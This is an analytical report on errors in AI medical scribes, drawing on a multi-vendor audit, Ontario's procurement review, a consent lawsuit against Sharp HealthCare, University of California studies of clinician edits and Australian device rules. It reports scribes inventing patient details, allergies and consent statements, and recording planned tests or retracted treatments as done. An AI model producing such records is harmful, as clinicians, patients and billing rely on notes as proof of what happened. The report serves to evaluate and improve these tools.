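### Examinations, tests and advice

Fox and colleagues sorted the surviving errors into 17 groups, ten of which matter most for unsaid content. The findings in the table include repeats of the same mistake, so the number of consultations is the better guide to how widespread an error was.

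| What the note did | Findings | Consultations | Scribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out or misstated allergies and medication | 111 | 33 | A, B, C |
| Invented the patient's name or sex | 93 | 34 | A, B, C |
| Left out a diagnosis the clinician had stated | 53 | 22 | A |
| Turned a relative time such as "yesterday" into a calendar date | 44 | 17 | B, C |
| Presented a remote consultation as a physical examination | 42 | 10 | B, C |
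| Recorded planned tests as done | 32 | 11 | A, B, C |
| Recorded advice nobody gave, or denials of symptoms nobody asked about | 20 | 8 | B, C |
| Recorded options under discussion as prescriptions or orders | 14 | 4 | A, C |
| Entered unmeasured or garbled values as vital signs | 13 | 4 | B, C |
| Recorded a treatment the clinician had just retracted | 11 | 1 | A, B |

In one of the telephone consultations, the clinician says that they would examine the patient at this point but can't. Scribe C's note still has a physical examination section, which describes the patient's rash. Clinical notes separate the history, which is what the patient reports, from the examination, which is what the clinician observes. The scribe recorded the patient's report as an examination finding. Even if the description matches the patient's words exactly, it is false under that heading because a reader will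 think a clinician saw the rash. Software that checks each statement against the transcript could easily miss the error, since the transcript does mention a rash.

Similarly, Scribe C entered a temperature that a patient had taken at home among the vital signs, as a clinical measurement, and changed it from 37°C to 13.7°C. A clinician would probably notice the wrong number, but if the scribe had copied it correctly, nothing in the note would have shown that the patient had taken the reading.

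The scribes also recorded plans as completed acts. A clinician wanted an ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and planned to arrange it with reception if a slot was free. The note recorded the ECG as performed in the clinic that day. In another consultation, the clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescriptions. In a third, the clinician asked whether an earlier doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and Scribe C recorded that the patient had received that advice during the consultation.

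A clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint for the thumb, and then retracted it: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A wrote "Thumb spica applied". The published classifications of scribe errors had no category for this, because the scribe had neither invented the splint nor reversed a denial. All 11 findings come from that one consultation, so they show that the error can happen but not how often.

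Most of these notes use words that somebody said, but present a report as an observation, a question as advice, or a plan as something already done. An instruction that only forbids the model to add new medical content would not prevent many of these errors. A drafting rule also has to require the note to preserve who reported something and whether it had happened yet.

### Why a recorded act differs from an inferred diagnosis

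Later evidence can often correct a wrong diagnosis. If a note wrongly lists type 2 diabetes for the woman on metformin, another blood test or a question to her doctor can reveal the mistake next year. But nobody can repeat last Tuesday's appointment to find out whether the doctor looked at her feet.

A false record of an act, such as an ECG, also removes a colleague's reason to do it. A false diagnosis can do great harm too, but it often leads to further tests or treatment, which may reveal the mistake.

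Probability is also a poorer guide for recording acts than for recording diagnoses. Suppose a clinic's doctors examine the patient's feet at 95 of every 100 diabetes reviews, and the scribe adds "feet examined" to all 100 notes. The scribe is right 95% of the time, which would be enough to justify many inferred diagnoses. But a nurse who searches the records for patients whose feet nobody has checked will find none of the five. Clinics record a routine act to show which patients had it, and the notes can't show that if the scribe fills in what usually happens.

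A draft can still include some acts that nobody announced. If a doctor says "deep breath in, and again", and then "your chest sounds clear", it is safe to write that she listened to the chest, because the evidence comes from this consultation. The fact that doctors usually listen to the chest of a patient with a cough is not evidence that this doctor did. An inference rule could allow general medical knowledge to support a diagnosis, preferably with a mark, but require some sign in the source before the draft records an act.

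Records of acts matter this much because other people treat them as proof. When Abridge (2025) announced that its software would be used at Sharp HealthCare, a hospital and clinic group in San Diego, it quoted Brian Lichtenstein, one of the group's physicians, as saying, "If you didn't write it down, it didn't happen". He said that even a careful doctor may document eight of the ten things she did, and that the software helps capture all ten. Abridge also pointed out that clinicians are paid partly on the basis of their records. Adding the two missing items is useful if the doctor did them, but if the draft includes an eleventh that she didn't do, the clinic may charge for it.

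The doctor who signs a record may be unsure what is wrong with the patient, but she normally knows whether she examined him. She should therefore be able to answer reliably when the draft has a question or placeholder about an act. An error in an unmarked sentence gets corrected only if she notices it. Fox and colleagues did not measure how many of the errors a signer would catch, though they expect fluent ones to be easy to miss.

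### Invented details and the missing patient record

When a recording left out something that a note normally contains, the products often made it up. When one patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. A patient who gave his name as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman". Several of Scribe A's notes called the patient female from the first line, although the transcript didn't specify the patient's sex. A visible gap would have been accurate in each case, but Fox and colleagues did not count how often the products left a gap instead of inventing a detail.

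Some of the dates are more defensible. A patient said that the pain "started yesterday", and Scribe C's note dated it to August 9, 2026. The product had counted back from the day the researchers played the recording. In a clinic it would have the date of the appointment, and the conversion would help someone reading the note a year later. Other dates had no such basis. One patient said "last December", and the note gave the date as December 2025, a year that nobody had mentioned and that did not fit the patient's stated age.

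Many clinics link the scribe to the patient's record, which would supply the name, the sex and the date of the appointment. Fox and colleagues therefore recalculated the main result without errors involving these details. Without the invented identities, 27.3% of notes still had at least one error. Also excluding the conversions of relative times lowered this to 24.8%, or 140 notes. These two types of error made up 22% of all the findings, but only 37 of the 177 faulty notes had no other errors.

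The 24.8% assumes that a record would have prevented every error in those two groups and none in the others, so it is not a forecast for a linked system. A record that lists the patient's drugs and allergies would surely have prevented some of the other errors too. It might also cause new mistakes, for example when an old medication list contradicts what the patient says today. None of the products had a record, so none could have made that kind of mistake. A record is least likely to prevent the errors about acts, because it covers what happened before the appointment and can't show whether the clinician examined the patient during it.

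### What the notes left out

In the largest group of errors, the notes dropped or distorted information about allergies and medication. One note recorded a new prescription but left out the patient's answer to the clinician's question about allergies. Some notes instead added information. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but Scribe B recorded an allergy to aspirin. Doctors give aspirin when they suspect a heart attack, so a false allergy could lead them to withhold it. The safest draft would have shown the signer that the clinician asked about allergies and that the answer was inaudible.

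Scribe A repeatedly left out diagnoses that clinicians had stated. One clinician told a patient, "I think your symptoms are suggestive of something called gastroenteritis". The note included the resulting advice but no diagnosis. The same thing happened in 22 consultations and with both note formats that Scribe A offered. Fox and colleagues attribute it to how the product lays out notes.

Strict fidelity to what was said would have prevented this error, because the clinician stated the diagnosis aloud. With the diagnosis missing from the record, the next doctor has to infer what the patient was told directly.

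None of the findings about telephone examinations or converted dates involved Scribe A, which also had the fewest findings per note. The audit can't confirm that Scribe A is more cautious, avoiding invention but leaving things out, because it worked from clean transcripts while the other two worked from audio. Scribe A also recorded planned tests as done and, in one consultation, a splint that the clinician never applied. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products for similar reasons.

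Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors that survived review, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by other teams. The gap probably has more to do with the review than with the scribes, because the reviewing models upheld 24.6% of the suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. A reviewer can check for a fabrication by searching the transcript, but has to judge whether a note needed to include a missing fact, and a model that has to refute whatever it can will usually find an argument that it didn't. The models also rejected some omissions because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, even if a reader would not have looked there. When Fox and colleagues counted notes instead of errors, 15.4% had an omission, close to the 18% in a pilot study in which physicians reviewed their own AI-drafted notes.

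### Two instructions, two error rates

To test how far the result depended on the reviewers' instructions, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidate errors from a fifth of the notes again. The model, evidence and settings stayed the same. The original instructions were to "REFUTE it if at all defensible" and to reject a candidate when in doubt. The new instructions were to judge as an informal reviewer would before signing the note, and to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if it was minor or arguable.

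| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with GPT-5.4 deciding ties | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The two studies use "strict" and "lenient" in opposite senses. The strict instruction requires strong grounds for calling something an error, so it excuses sound clinical inferences. In Augnito's experiment, the lenient judge was the one that accepted inferences. In both studies, the error rate fell steeply when the reviewer was allowed to excuse such inferences.

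After the instruction changed, Claude upheld 902 candidate errors that it had previously rejected and rejected none that it had previously upheld. The choice of model also mattered, though much less. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in twice as many notes as Claude did, so the audit's main figure of 31.3% depends partly on how strictly the chosen model judged candidate errors.

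Augnito's researchers argued that the correct standard accepts sound inferences and that the literal standard measures the wrong thing. Fox and colleagues reply that neither standard is inherently more correct, and that an error rate can be interpreted only alongside the instructions that produced it. This is hard to fault as a rule for comparing products, because a hospital that reads "6% errors" in one brochure and "24%" in another can't tell which scribe is better until it knows how each company counted. Composo, where the study was carried out, sells evaluation tools and benefits when buyers ask how errors were counted, but it has published its prompts and findings so that others can repeat the count.

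The reply is less help to someone deciding what a draft may contain, because two standards can both be legitimate ways of counting errors while only one suits a given record. The experiment's strict instruction also excuses sound inferences along with paraphrases, documentation conventions and trivial discrepancies, so the published totals don't show how many of the extra errors under the lenient instruction were inferences. Misplaced text accounts for part of the change. The strict panel upheld 4.3% of the candidate errors about text under the wrong heading, and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%.

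Few candidate errors about acts survived the strict instruction. Of the candidates in which a note presented a plan or possibility as done or definite, only 4.5% survived, the lowest rate of any category. The rate was 8.0% for history written up as examination, compared with 32.2% for wrong doses and measurements. Claude may have proposed weaker candidates in those categories to begin with. A reviewer told to accept any reasonable defence will also accept that "ECG performed" is loose wording for an ECG the clinician had decided on. Fox and colleagues think their audit understates plans recorded as done more than any other kind of error.

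### Ontario's 20 approved scribes

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published in May, covers scribes that the government had already approved. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the notes that each bidder's product generated. They found inaccuracies in the notes from all twenty vendors that were later approved.

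Nine of the 20 products fabricated information or added suggestions to the treatment plan, such as a referral for therapy or a blood test that nobody in the recording mentioned. Some notes said "no masses found", which reads as an examination result, and others said the patient was anxious, though neither had come up. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

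These are shares of products, not of notes, so they aren't comparable to the 31.3%. The nine can include both a product that makes a mistake in one note out of a hundred and a product that makes one in every note. But with only two recordings, a product that rarely invents anything would probably not have done so in the test, so nine out of 20 is worrying. The vendors generated the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them, but the Auditor General of Ontario pointed out that they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result.

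The accuracy of the notes counted for 20 of the 530 points, or about 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario counted for 30%. A vendor needed 371 points in total, but there was no minimum in any category, so it could have scored zero for accuracy and still won approval. The approved vendors scored an average of 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight in future purchases, replying that the mandatory and technical criteria together already gave them an appropriate weight. The mandatory criteria were presumably those of the first stage, in which vendors only had to declare that their products met the requirements. The agency did agree to set minimum scores in future. It also agreed with a recommendation that scribes should make doctors confirm they have reviewed each note, but committed only to finding out with vendors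 whether that was feasible. OntarioMD, which had helped design the purchase, had issued guidelines telling doctors to review the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had.

The province relies heavily on that review. A working group at the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considered the inaccuracies a manageable risk if purchasing is disciplined and a person reviews the notes. British policy rests on the same assumption. The Auditor General of Ontario had cited NHS England's rule that health organisations should use only scribes registered as medical devices. But in July 2026, Fox and colleagues report, the British regulator issued guidance under which a scribe that summarises a consultation is not a medical device, because the summary is for a clinician to review.

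According to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), Shelley Spence, the auditor general, noticed that her doctor was using a scribe at an appointment about her voice, and asked the doctor to look at the transcript afterwards. The request was sensible, and she seems to have made it because she had read the assessors' comments. Most patients haven't read them, and some don't know that a scribe is in use.

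### The Sharp complaint: a record of consent

Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare in the San Diego Superior Court on 26 November 2025. Medscape Medical News' *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent* describes his account. He says a clinician used Abridge's software to record his routine physical examination at a Sharp clinic in July 2025 without telling him or asking for his consent. He says he later read in the patient portal that he had been "advised" of the recording and had "consented", which he alleges in the complaint is false.

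No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true. Saucedo wants damages, a correction of the records and an order against using the tool without proper consent. He also wants to represent other patients, and estimates in the complaint that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 of them. Sharp declined to comment on the case but told Medscape Medical News that patient safety and privacy were priorities.

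Reports of the complaint differ on where the sentence about consent came from. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025), published by the San Diego broadcaster KPBS, says that according to the lawsuit Abridge "automatically inserted" the incorrect statements, which could mean that a language model made them up. But the passage that Medscape Medical News quotes from the complaint alleges that the defendants, Sharp and its medical groups, "used boilerplate language" although they knew they had no reliable procedure for obtaining consent. Boilerplate suggests a template that puts the same sentence in every note, whatever anyone said.

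The remedy depends on where the sentence came from. If a model wrote it because notes of this kind usually contain it, the developer has to change the model or its instructions, and a check against the transcript might catch the error. If a template produced it, no inference took place, so a more accurate model would not remove it, and the clinic has to change the template. Either way, the patient's record contains a statement about his conduct that nobody took from his visit.

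Consent is also an act that a scribe often cannot hear. In California, both the patient and the clinician generally have to agree before the recording begins, according to *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* in Becker's Hospital Review. A clinician who follows this rule asks before switching on the software, so the recording contains neither the question nor the answer. This makes it tempting to add a standard sentence saying that the patient consented, and it also means that the recording might not settle a dispute like Saucedo's.

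General knowledge can't settle whether a clinician asked to record a patient, which is the point in dispute. Suppose 98% of patients agree when asked. Then this patient would probably have agreed too, but the clinician may never have asked. A wrong guess also creates false evidence that the clinic obeyed the law, in a document that the patient didn't write and may never read.

*New class action targets healthcare AI recordings*, from the American employment law firm Fisher Phillips, draws a similar conclusion from the case. It advises businesses to switch off any feature that inserts a consent statement by default, to have a person confirm consent each time, and to keep that confirmation separate from the fields the software fills in. In a clinical note, the equivalent is a placeholder that only the signer can complete. Abridge's support materials already suggest wording clinicians can use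 to ask the patient's permission, but a suggested script doesn't record whether anyone used it.

Saucedo asked Sharp and Abridge to delete the recording. According to the complaint, Sharp's staff told him the vendor keeps such data for 30 days and couldn't delete it sooner, and offered to remove or change the note instead. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* listed the case as still open in April 2026. By then, patients had filed a similar lawsuit against two other California health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, whose clinicians had also recorded visits with Abridge.

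## What clinicians change in AI drafts at the University of California

Clinicians can change an AI draft before signing it, and a health system that keeps both versions can compare them. Researchers at the University of California have done this with tens of thousands of notes. Several of their studies examine what clinicians add, delete and reword, and one counts hedges, words such as "likely" or "possibly" that make a statement less certain.

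### Hedges added and removed

*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares drafts from two commercial scribes with clinicians' final notes. Clinicians could use a scribe for up to four sections of a note: the history, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. The researchers excluded sections with no clinician text or no recorded specialty, which left 62,811 pairs of draft and final sections. One vendor's scribe wrote 47,403 of the drafts and the other's wrote 15,408.

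Software matched each sentence in a draft to a similar one in the final note. It counted the draft sentence as unchanged if the similarity score was 97 or more, as reworded by the clinician if the score was from 75 up to 97, and as dropped if no sentence scored at least 75. It counted any unmatched sentence in the final note as new. It then compared the reworded sentences word by word.

Zhou and colleagues searched for hedges using a list of 536 terms, which they merged from two published lists. Three reviewers labelled each term +1 if it made a statement less certain, −1 if it made it more certain and 0 if it did neither. A section's score was the total for the terms clinicians added minus the total for the terms they removed. Changing "the patient has viral infection" to "the patient likely has viral infection" would score +1.

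| In reworded text | Towards hedging or uncertainty | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges added or removed | 10,381 | 6,990 |
| Sections that gained their first hedge or lost their last | 4,803 | 3,135 |
| Sections with a positive or negative score | 3,440 | 2,516 |

The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly", which clinicians made 71 times. In both vendors' drafts, edits more often made the wording less certain than more certain, and the differences are too large to be due to chance.

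The tendency is still weak. Almost 90% of sections had no hedging edit, and 42% of those with a shift became more certain. The average score was 0.02 across all sections and 0.23 across those with a hedging edit. Clinicians also lengthened the text they reworded by about 43%, from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45, while the number of hedges grew by 49%. Hedges per 100 words rose only from 2.9 to 3.0, so most of the extra hedges came with extra text.

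The word list distorts the scores somewhat. It has 386 terms for uncertainty and 46 for certainty, so longer text tends to score as less certain. Eight of the ten most common swaps involve "or" or "if", which often have nothing to do with doubt, as in "return if the pain gets worse". The scoring also misses real changes. "Likely" already has the maximum score of +1, so replacing it with "possibly" can't raise a section's score, and the most common swap in the study doesn't count as a shift towards uncertainty.

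Clinicians edited the AI drafts mostly by deleting and adding sentences. They dropped 216,199 sentences, wrote 165,939 new ones and reworded 52,542. The new sentences contained 77,981 hedges, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how many hedges were in the dropped sentences, so it is unknown whether the notes had more or fewer hedges overall after editing.

### Why a doctor adds "likely"

When a doctor changes "due to" to "likely due to", the AI scribe may have dropped a "likely" that she said aloud, or drawn a conclusion that she hadn't reached. It may also have reported her correctly, and she prefers more cautious wording in writing. The edit looks the same in each case, so a reader can't tell which happened by comparing the draft with the edited note.

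All of these reasons come up in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, an interview study of 30 clinicians at UC Irvine. One complained of saying "possibly this" and finding it in the draft "as if it's definitive". Another said the draft presents a diagnosis as confirmed unless the clinician explicitly says the tests are meant to confirm it. A primary care clinician said that in an assessment, clinicians can write only that neuropathy is "likely due to" diabetes, because there are always other possibilities. A specialist had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the patient turned out to have it.

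Software that kept strictly to the doctor's words would not have dropped "possibly". To avoid recording the unconfirmed diagnosis, it would also need a rule that ordering a test is not evidence of its result. In the neuropathy and lupus examples, though, the draft may have matched what the doctor said. If so, the software could match those edits only by adding doubt that she hadn't expressed.

Some of the clinicians wanted the AI to hedge in its drafts. One said "we tend to hedge more in medicine", and another expected to make fewer corrections if it hedged by default. A third wanted the wording to depend on the strength of the evidence, which is close to what Zhou and colleagues recommend.

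Default hedging might save some editing, but it would make hedges less informative. If software writes "likely" before every diagnosis, the next reader can't tell a doctor who is sure from one who is waiting for a biopsy. Doctors who are sure would also have to delete the word, and the 2,516 sections that became more certain suggest that they already do this fairly often. A doctor may word her own opinion defensively because she answers for the note, but software that hedges by default does so regardless of how sure she is.

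### Additions and deletions

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) classified 713 edits in 200 notes drafted by the same two vendors' scribes. Only 4.1% of the edits changed how certain a statement was. More involved tests, procedures and orders (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%), medication (27.3%) or diagnoses (25.9%), and some edits fell into more than one category. The eight people who classified the edits agreed only moderately, so these shares are approximate.

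Clinicians often know things that the microphone can't pick up. They added sensation scores for individual fingers to a hand surgery note, and changed "a disintegrating disc" to "a bulging disc" in another note. The two phrases describe different findings, so the clinician may have been relying on a scan, though Guo and colleagues treat the edit as a change from everyday to medical language. Transcripts also omit facial expressions, movements and silences. epocrates' *AI scribes capture the words, but can miss the meaning* (2026), a summary of a review from the University of Edinburgh, advises clinicians to add their own observations to each draft.

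Clinicians also add details for insurers. A neurosurgeon interviewed at UC Irvine said a note may have to show a certain number of weeks of physical therapy before an insurer will approve an operation. An oncology clinician said billing for consent discussions requires clinicians to "list everything", in more detail than they would naturally give a patient. If such a list includes a risk that nobody mentioned to the patient, the signed note is wrong even though a person wrote it. A developer who used these edits as training data could teach a model to record advice that nobody gave.

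Clinicians also put back things that people said. Several interviewees added notes of symptoms that the patient had denied when asked, because the drafts tended to leave out negative answers. A strictly faithful draft could include these answers without inferring anything.

Clinicians mostly shorten the drafts. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, analysed 71,173 sections that Abridge's software had drafted at UC Irvine. The final versions contained 28.1% fewer everyday terms for medical matters and 29.1% fewer clinical terms. Direct swaps, such as replacing "high blood pressure" with "hypertension", accounted for only about 1.2% of the everyday terms that clinicians removed. The method misses swaps that aren't in its dictionary, but this share is so small that translation is probably a minor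 part of the editing.

Some deletions correct serious errors. In the interviews, clinicians described a draft that gave a patient their spouse's transplant history. Another draft included a conversation that started when a nurse came into the room and concerned a different patient's chemotherapy. Clinicians also removed diagnoses that the software had created from passing remarks. Other deleted text may have been accurate. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians removed or rewrote clauses such as "which she believes are related to her thyroid condition". The patient may well have said this and wanted it in her record, so a deletion doesn't prove that the scribe made a mistake.

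### Specialties and individuals

Clinicians in different specialties find different things missing from a general-purpose draft. Rheumatologists told the interviewers that drafts often left out whether a patient's disease activity was low, moderate or high. In the notes that Guo and colleagues read, cardiologists added how much exertion brings on a symptom. Specialties also differed in how much they hedged in the study by Zhou and colleagues, where dermatologists' edits leaned furthest towards uncertainty (an average score of 0.49) and endocrinologists' edits leaned towards certainty (−0.26). This may be because dermatologists are more often waiting for a biopsy, but the researchers did not adjust for differences in patients or in which scribe each specialty used.

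Clinicians may edit a draft heavily even when they have no concerns about its quality. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at UC Davis in which 31 physicians rated some of their own drafts for errors and the vendor measured how much they edited the AI's text. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% in family practice, yet reported no quality concerns in any of the 26 drafts they rated. Much of their rewriting was probably to change the style or add detail, though only three of these specialists took part, and the drafts they rated may not be the ones whose edits the vendor measured.

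Individual doctors differed even more. At UC Davis, the average share of words a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. At UC Irvine, Cho and colleagues sorted 207 clinicians by how they edited and found 175 moderate editors, 28 who rewrote drafts heavily and four with no measured change in any section. The pattern did not differ significantly between groups of specialties. So although a template for each specialty can supply the right headings and details, many doctors will still want something different.

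### Too much and too little

At UC San Francisco, clinicians could comment on a draft inside the scribe app. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* analyses 467 of these comments along with the survey responses mentioned earlier. Medication errors, including misspelt drug names and wrong doses, were the largest group of safety complaints, at 18.5%. Another 15.1% concerned discussions the draft had left out or cut short, such as the options for surgery and their risks. Clinicians also complained of assessments that covered issues nobody had discussed. Survey respondents reported missing histories, missing examinations and a lack of clinical reasoning.

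A scribe can add issues nobody discussed and omit surgical options in the same note, so these complaints don't necessarily reflect different tastes among clinicians. Telling the model to infer less might remove the undiscussed issues but wouldn't restore the missing options, while asking for more complete notes could bring the options back but also lead the model to invent more.

Clinicians also disagree about what a draft should contain. One clinician at UC Irvine wanted the system to "record what the clinician says" and not produce "its own version". A psychiatrist in the same study found the assessments "severely lacking", because psychiatry involves "reading between the lines" and working out what patients may mean. The psychiatrist may not have wanted software to do this, though. A wrong guess about what a psychiatric patient meant could be hard for anyone else to detect.

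Doctors can avoid the guesswork by explaining their reasoning aloud, but they also disagree about whether to do this. In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation in England, clinicians said the scribe did not reliably capture why they had asked a question. Some thought explaining their reasons aloud was good practice, while others found it disrupted the way they normally talked to patients.

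*An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* (Atiku and Olakotan, 2026), an analysis of comments in clinicians' forums on Reddit, shows an even wider range. One commenter left most assessments and plans "as AI writes it", while another called the same part of the note "borderline useless". A third proposed an AI-written note for billing and a separate space where doctors write what other doctors need to know. Reddit users are anonymous and unrepresentative, so the comments don't show how common these views are.

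### One default or a setting for each user

Clinicians have asked for more control over AI drafts. A doctor quoted in *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* wanted notes "more in my own voice", and interviewees at UC Irvine wanted to choose a note's length and contents. Existing settings don't always give them that control. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) reports a complaint that one scribe's "concise" option produced sentence fragments and kept changing the format.

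Abridge now lets clinicians revise a note with instructions in plain language, and gives the example "Make the assessment more concise and make the differential explicit". The differential is the list of diagnoses that a doctor is considering. The model can shorten the assessment using only what is already there. But if the doctor never named the alternatives, the model has to infer which ones she was considering to make the differential explicit, so a request that seems stylistic can add inferred statements to the note.

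Length, headings, abbreviations and tone suit personal settings, since individuals differ so much and the choice seldom changes what a note claims. But the rule for whether the AI records what was implied affects everyone who relies on the note. A speaker quoted by the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons observed that notes "serve many masters". The people a record describes may expect something different from what its signer prefers.

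Suppose two doctors both treat the woman on metformin. One doctor's scribe infers diagnoses without marking them as inferred, while the other doctor has switched inference off. A colleague who reads "type 2 diabetes" in one note and finds no diagnosis in the other can't tell whether the doctors disagree or just use different settings.

A clinic could avoid this by setting one rule for everyone that the software must never state an inferred diagnosis without marking it as inferred. Each doctor could then choose whether to see a likely diagnosis as a marked statement or as a question. If the software requires the doctor to confirm the diagnosis before signing, its presence in the final note means that she agreed with it, whichever format she chose.

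### Text that nobody edited

At UC Davis, 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data had no edits, which doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians approved of them. Physicians there had at least one quality concern about roughly a third of the drafts they rated, so the unedited notes could all have been good, or many could have contained uncorrected errors. Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring the share of unedited notes, partly because a change could mean that physicians are reviewing less carefully.

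Reviewing takes time that many clinicians don't have, and one of the Reddit commenters pointed out that a system that rewards productivity discourages proofreading. Missing information is harder to notice than wrong information, according to *For the record*, a review of research on these tools. The review also cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A participant in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* called the software's imperfection "a good thing", because people would rely too much on a tool that never made mistakes.

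How far we can trust a statement that a clinician left unedited depends on how often clinicians catch errors. Suppose 80% of a scribe's inferred statements are right, and clinicians never change a correct one. If they correct nine out of ten wrong statements, about 98% of those left unedited are right. If they correct only one in ten, about 82% are right, barely more than before review. A system that learned each doctor's preferences from their edits would be least reliable for the doctors who review least, because it would treat every error they missed as something they wanted.

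A lack of comments in the feedback app is just as ambiguous. Of the 470 physicians at UC San Francisco, 415 never sent a written comment, and one of the others sent 151. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* cautions that doctors may correct an error without reporting it.

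## Australia's rule on diagnoses the clinician did not state

In Australia, whether an AI scribe is legally a medical device can depend on what it is allowed to infer. Guidance from the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, classes a scribe as an administrative tool if it only records, transcribes and translates conversations and adds no "new clinical content or suggestions" beyond what the health professional explicitly said. Summarising consultations and drafting letters also count as administrative. A scribe that suggests diagnoses, treatments or tests, or generates clinical conclusions, is likely to be a medical device. Its supplier must enter it in a national register before selling it, unless an exemption applies.

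The TGA allows suppliers to sell a scribe that writes inferred diagnoses if the product meets the requirements for a medical device. Writing a diagnosis the clinician did not state makes the software a device even if every clinician would agree with the diagnosis, so Augnito's argument that sound inferences belong in a note doesn't change the software's legal status.

### Summaries, codes, letters and "insights"

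The TGA contrasts an administrative and a device version of seven functions.

| Function | Administrative tool | Medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a patient's history | Presents or organises the complete information | Selects, ranks or analyses it to generate diagnostic or treatment suggestions |
| Drafting referral letters | Passes on what the practitioner stated or documented | Adds diagnostic or treatment suggestions |
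| Summarising a patient's record | Summarises without assessing clinical significance | Selects or interprets information to generate such suggestions |
| Medical coding | Assigns codes for what the encounter's documentation already contains | Generates diagnostic conclusions from the codes |
| Reference information | Displays it without applying it to a patient | Applies it to a patient to generate such suggestions |
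| Chatbot | Helps users search and manage information | Generates conclusions the practitioner had not identified |
| "Insights" | Organises or summarises existing information | Generates diagnoses, tests, treatments or follow-up the practitioner had not identified |

In one of the eight worked examples that accompany the table, the scribe summarises a consultation for the clinician to edit and adds nothing "beyond what was discussed during the encounter". This wording is slightly looser than the general rule because it also covers what the patient says. If a patient mentions "my diabetes" and the doctor never repeats the word, the two have discussed the diagnosis, but the health professional hasn't stated it. A draft that reports the diagnosis as the patient's own statement should be safe under either wording.

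The coding example is stricter. Clinical codes are standard labels for conditions and procedures, which clinics use to search records and send bills. An administrative scribe may suggest a code if someone named the condition, but it "does not deduce diagnoses or codes from any implicit information during the encounter". That excludes even what Abridge would grade as a reasonable inference. Strictness about codes makes sense because the code for type 2 diabetes looks the same whether the doctor named the disease or the software inferred it.

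A scribe that drafts discharge letters may add information from the patient's existing record, but it must not determine what in that record is relevant. The clinician has to review and approve the letter before using it.

In the "insights" example, a company advertises its scribe as an administrative tool and includes a disclaimer that it makes no clinical suggestions. But users can ask it to regenerate a summary with insights, which include possible diagnoses, follow-up and treatments. The TGA classes this product as a medical device.

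### Disclaimers, the exemption and the supplier's duties

The TGA judges a product by its intended purpose, which it determines from the labelling, instructions, advertising and technical documentation, and from how a reasonable user would use the product given its design. If a button produces diagnoses, a disclaimer saying "this product is not for diagnosis" doesn't change its purpose. The TGA expects developers to design out foreseeable misuse before resorting to warnings.

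Warnings also depend on users continuing to pay attention. According to Rebecca Bateson, a policy adviser at the TGA, one user said they had checked the scribe's output very thoroughly on the first day, but "it was so good that I stopped reviewing it thoroughly" (*How did AI scribes slip through the TGA loophole?*, The Medical Republic).

A maker's marketing claims can be enough to make a scribe a medical device. In another of the TGA's examples, a product works exactly like the administrative summariser and would produce the same notes, but it is a medical device because its maker claims that it guides diagnosis and treatment planning.

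If a scribe is a medical device, its supplier can stop selling it, remove the functions that make it a device, or apply for registration. The supplier must also reassess the product whenever an update might change its purpose. Alternatively, the product may qualify for an exemption for clinical decision support software, which only makes recommendations to a health professional. The recommendations must not replace clinical judgement, and the software must not analyse information from another medical device. It must also display how it arrived at each recommendation. An exempt product doesn't need to be on the register, but its supplier must notify the TGA and still meet the safety and performance principles for devices. Under the TGA's *Exemption for Certain Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), suppliers must also follow the advertising rules, and the regulator reviews notifications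 periodically.

The requirement to show how a recommendation was reached is similar to a rule that inferences must be marked. A draft that lists only "type 2 diabetes" doesn't meet it, but adding "inferred from metformin and blood sugar" goes some way towards doing so.

### The metformin consultation under the rule

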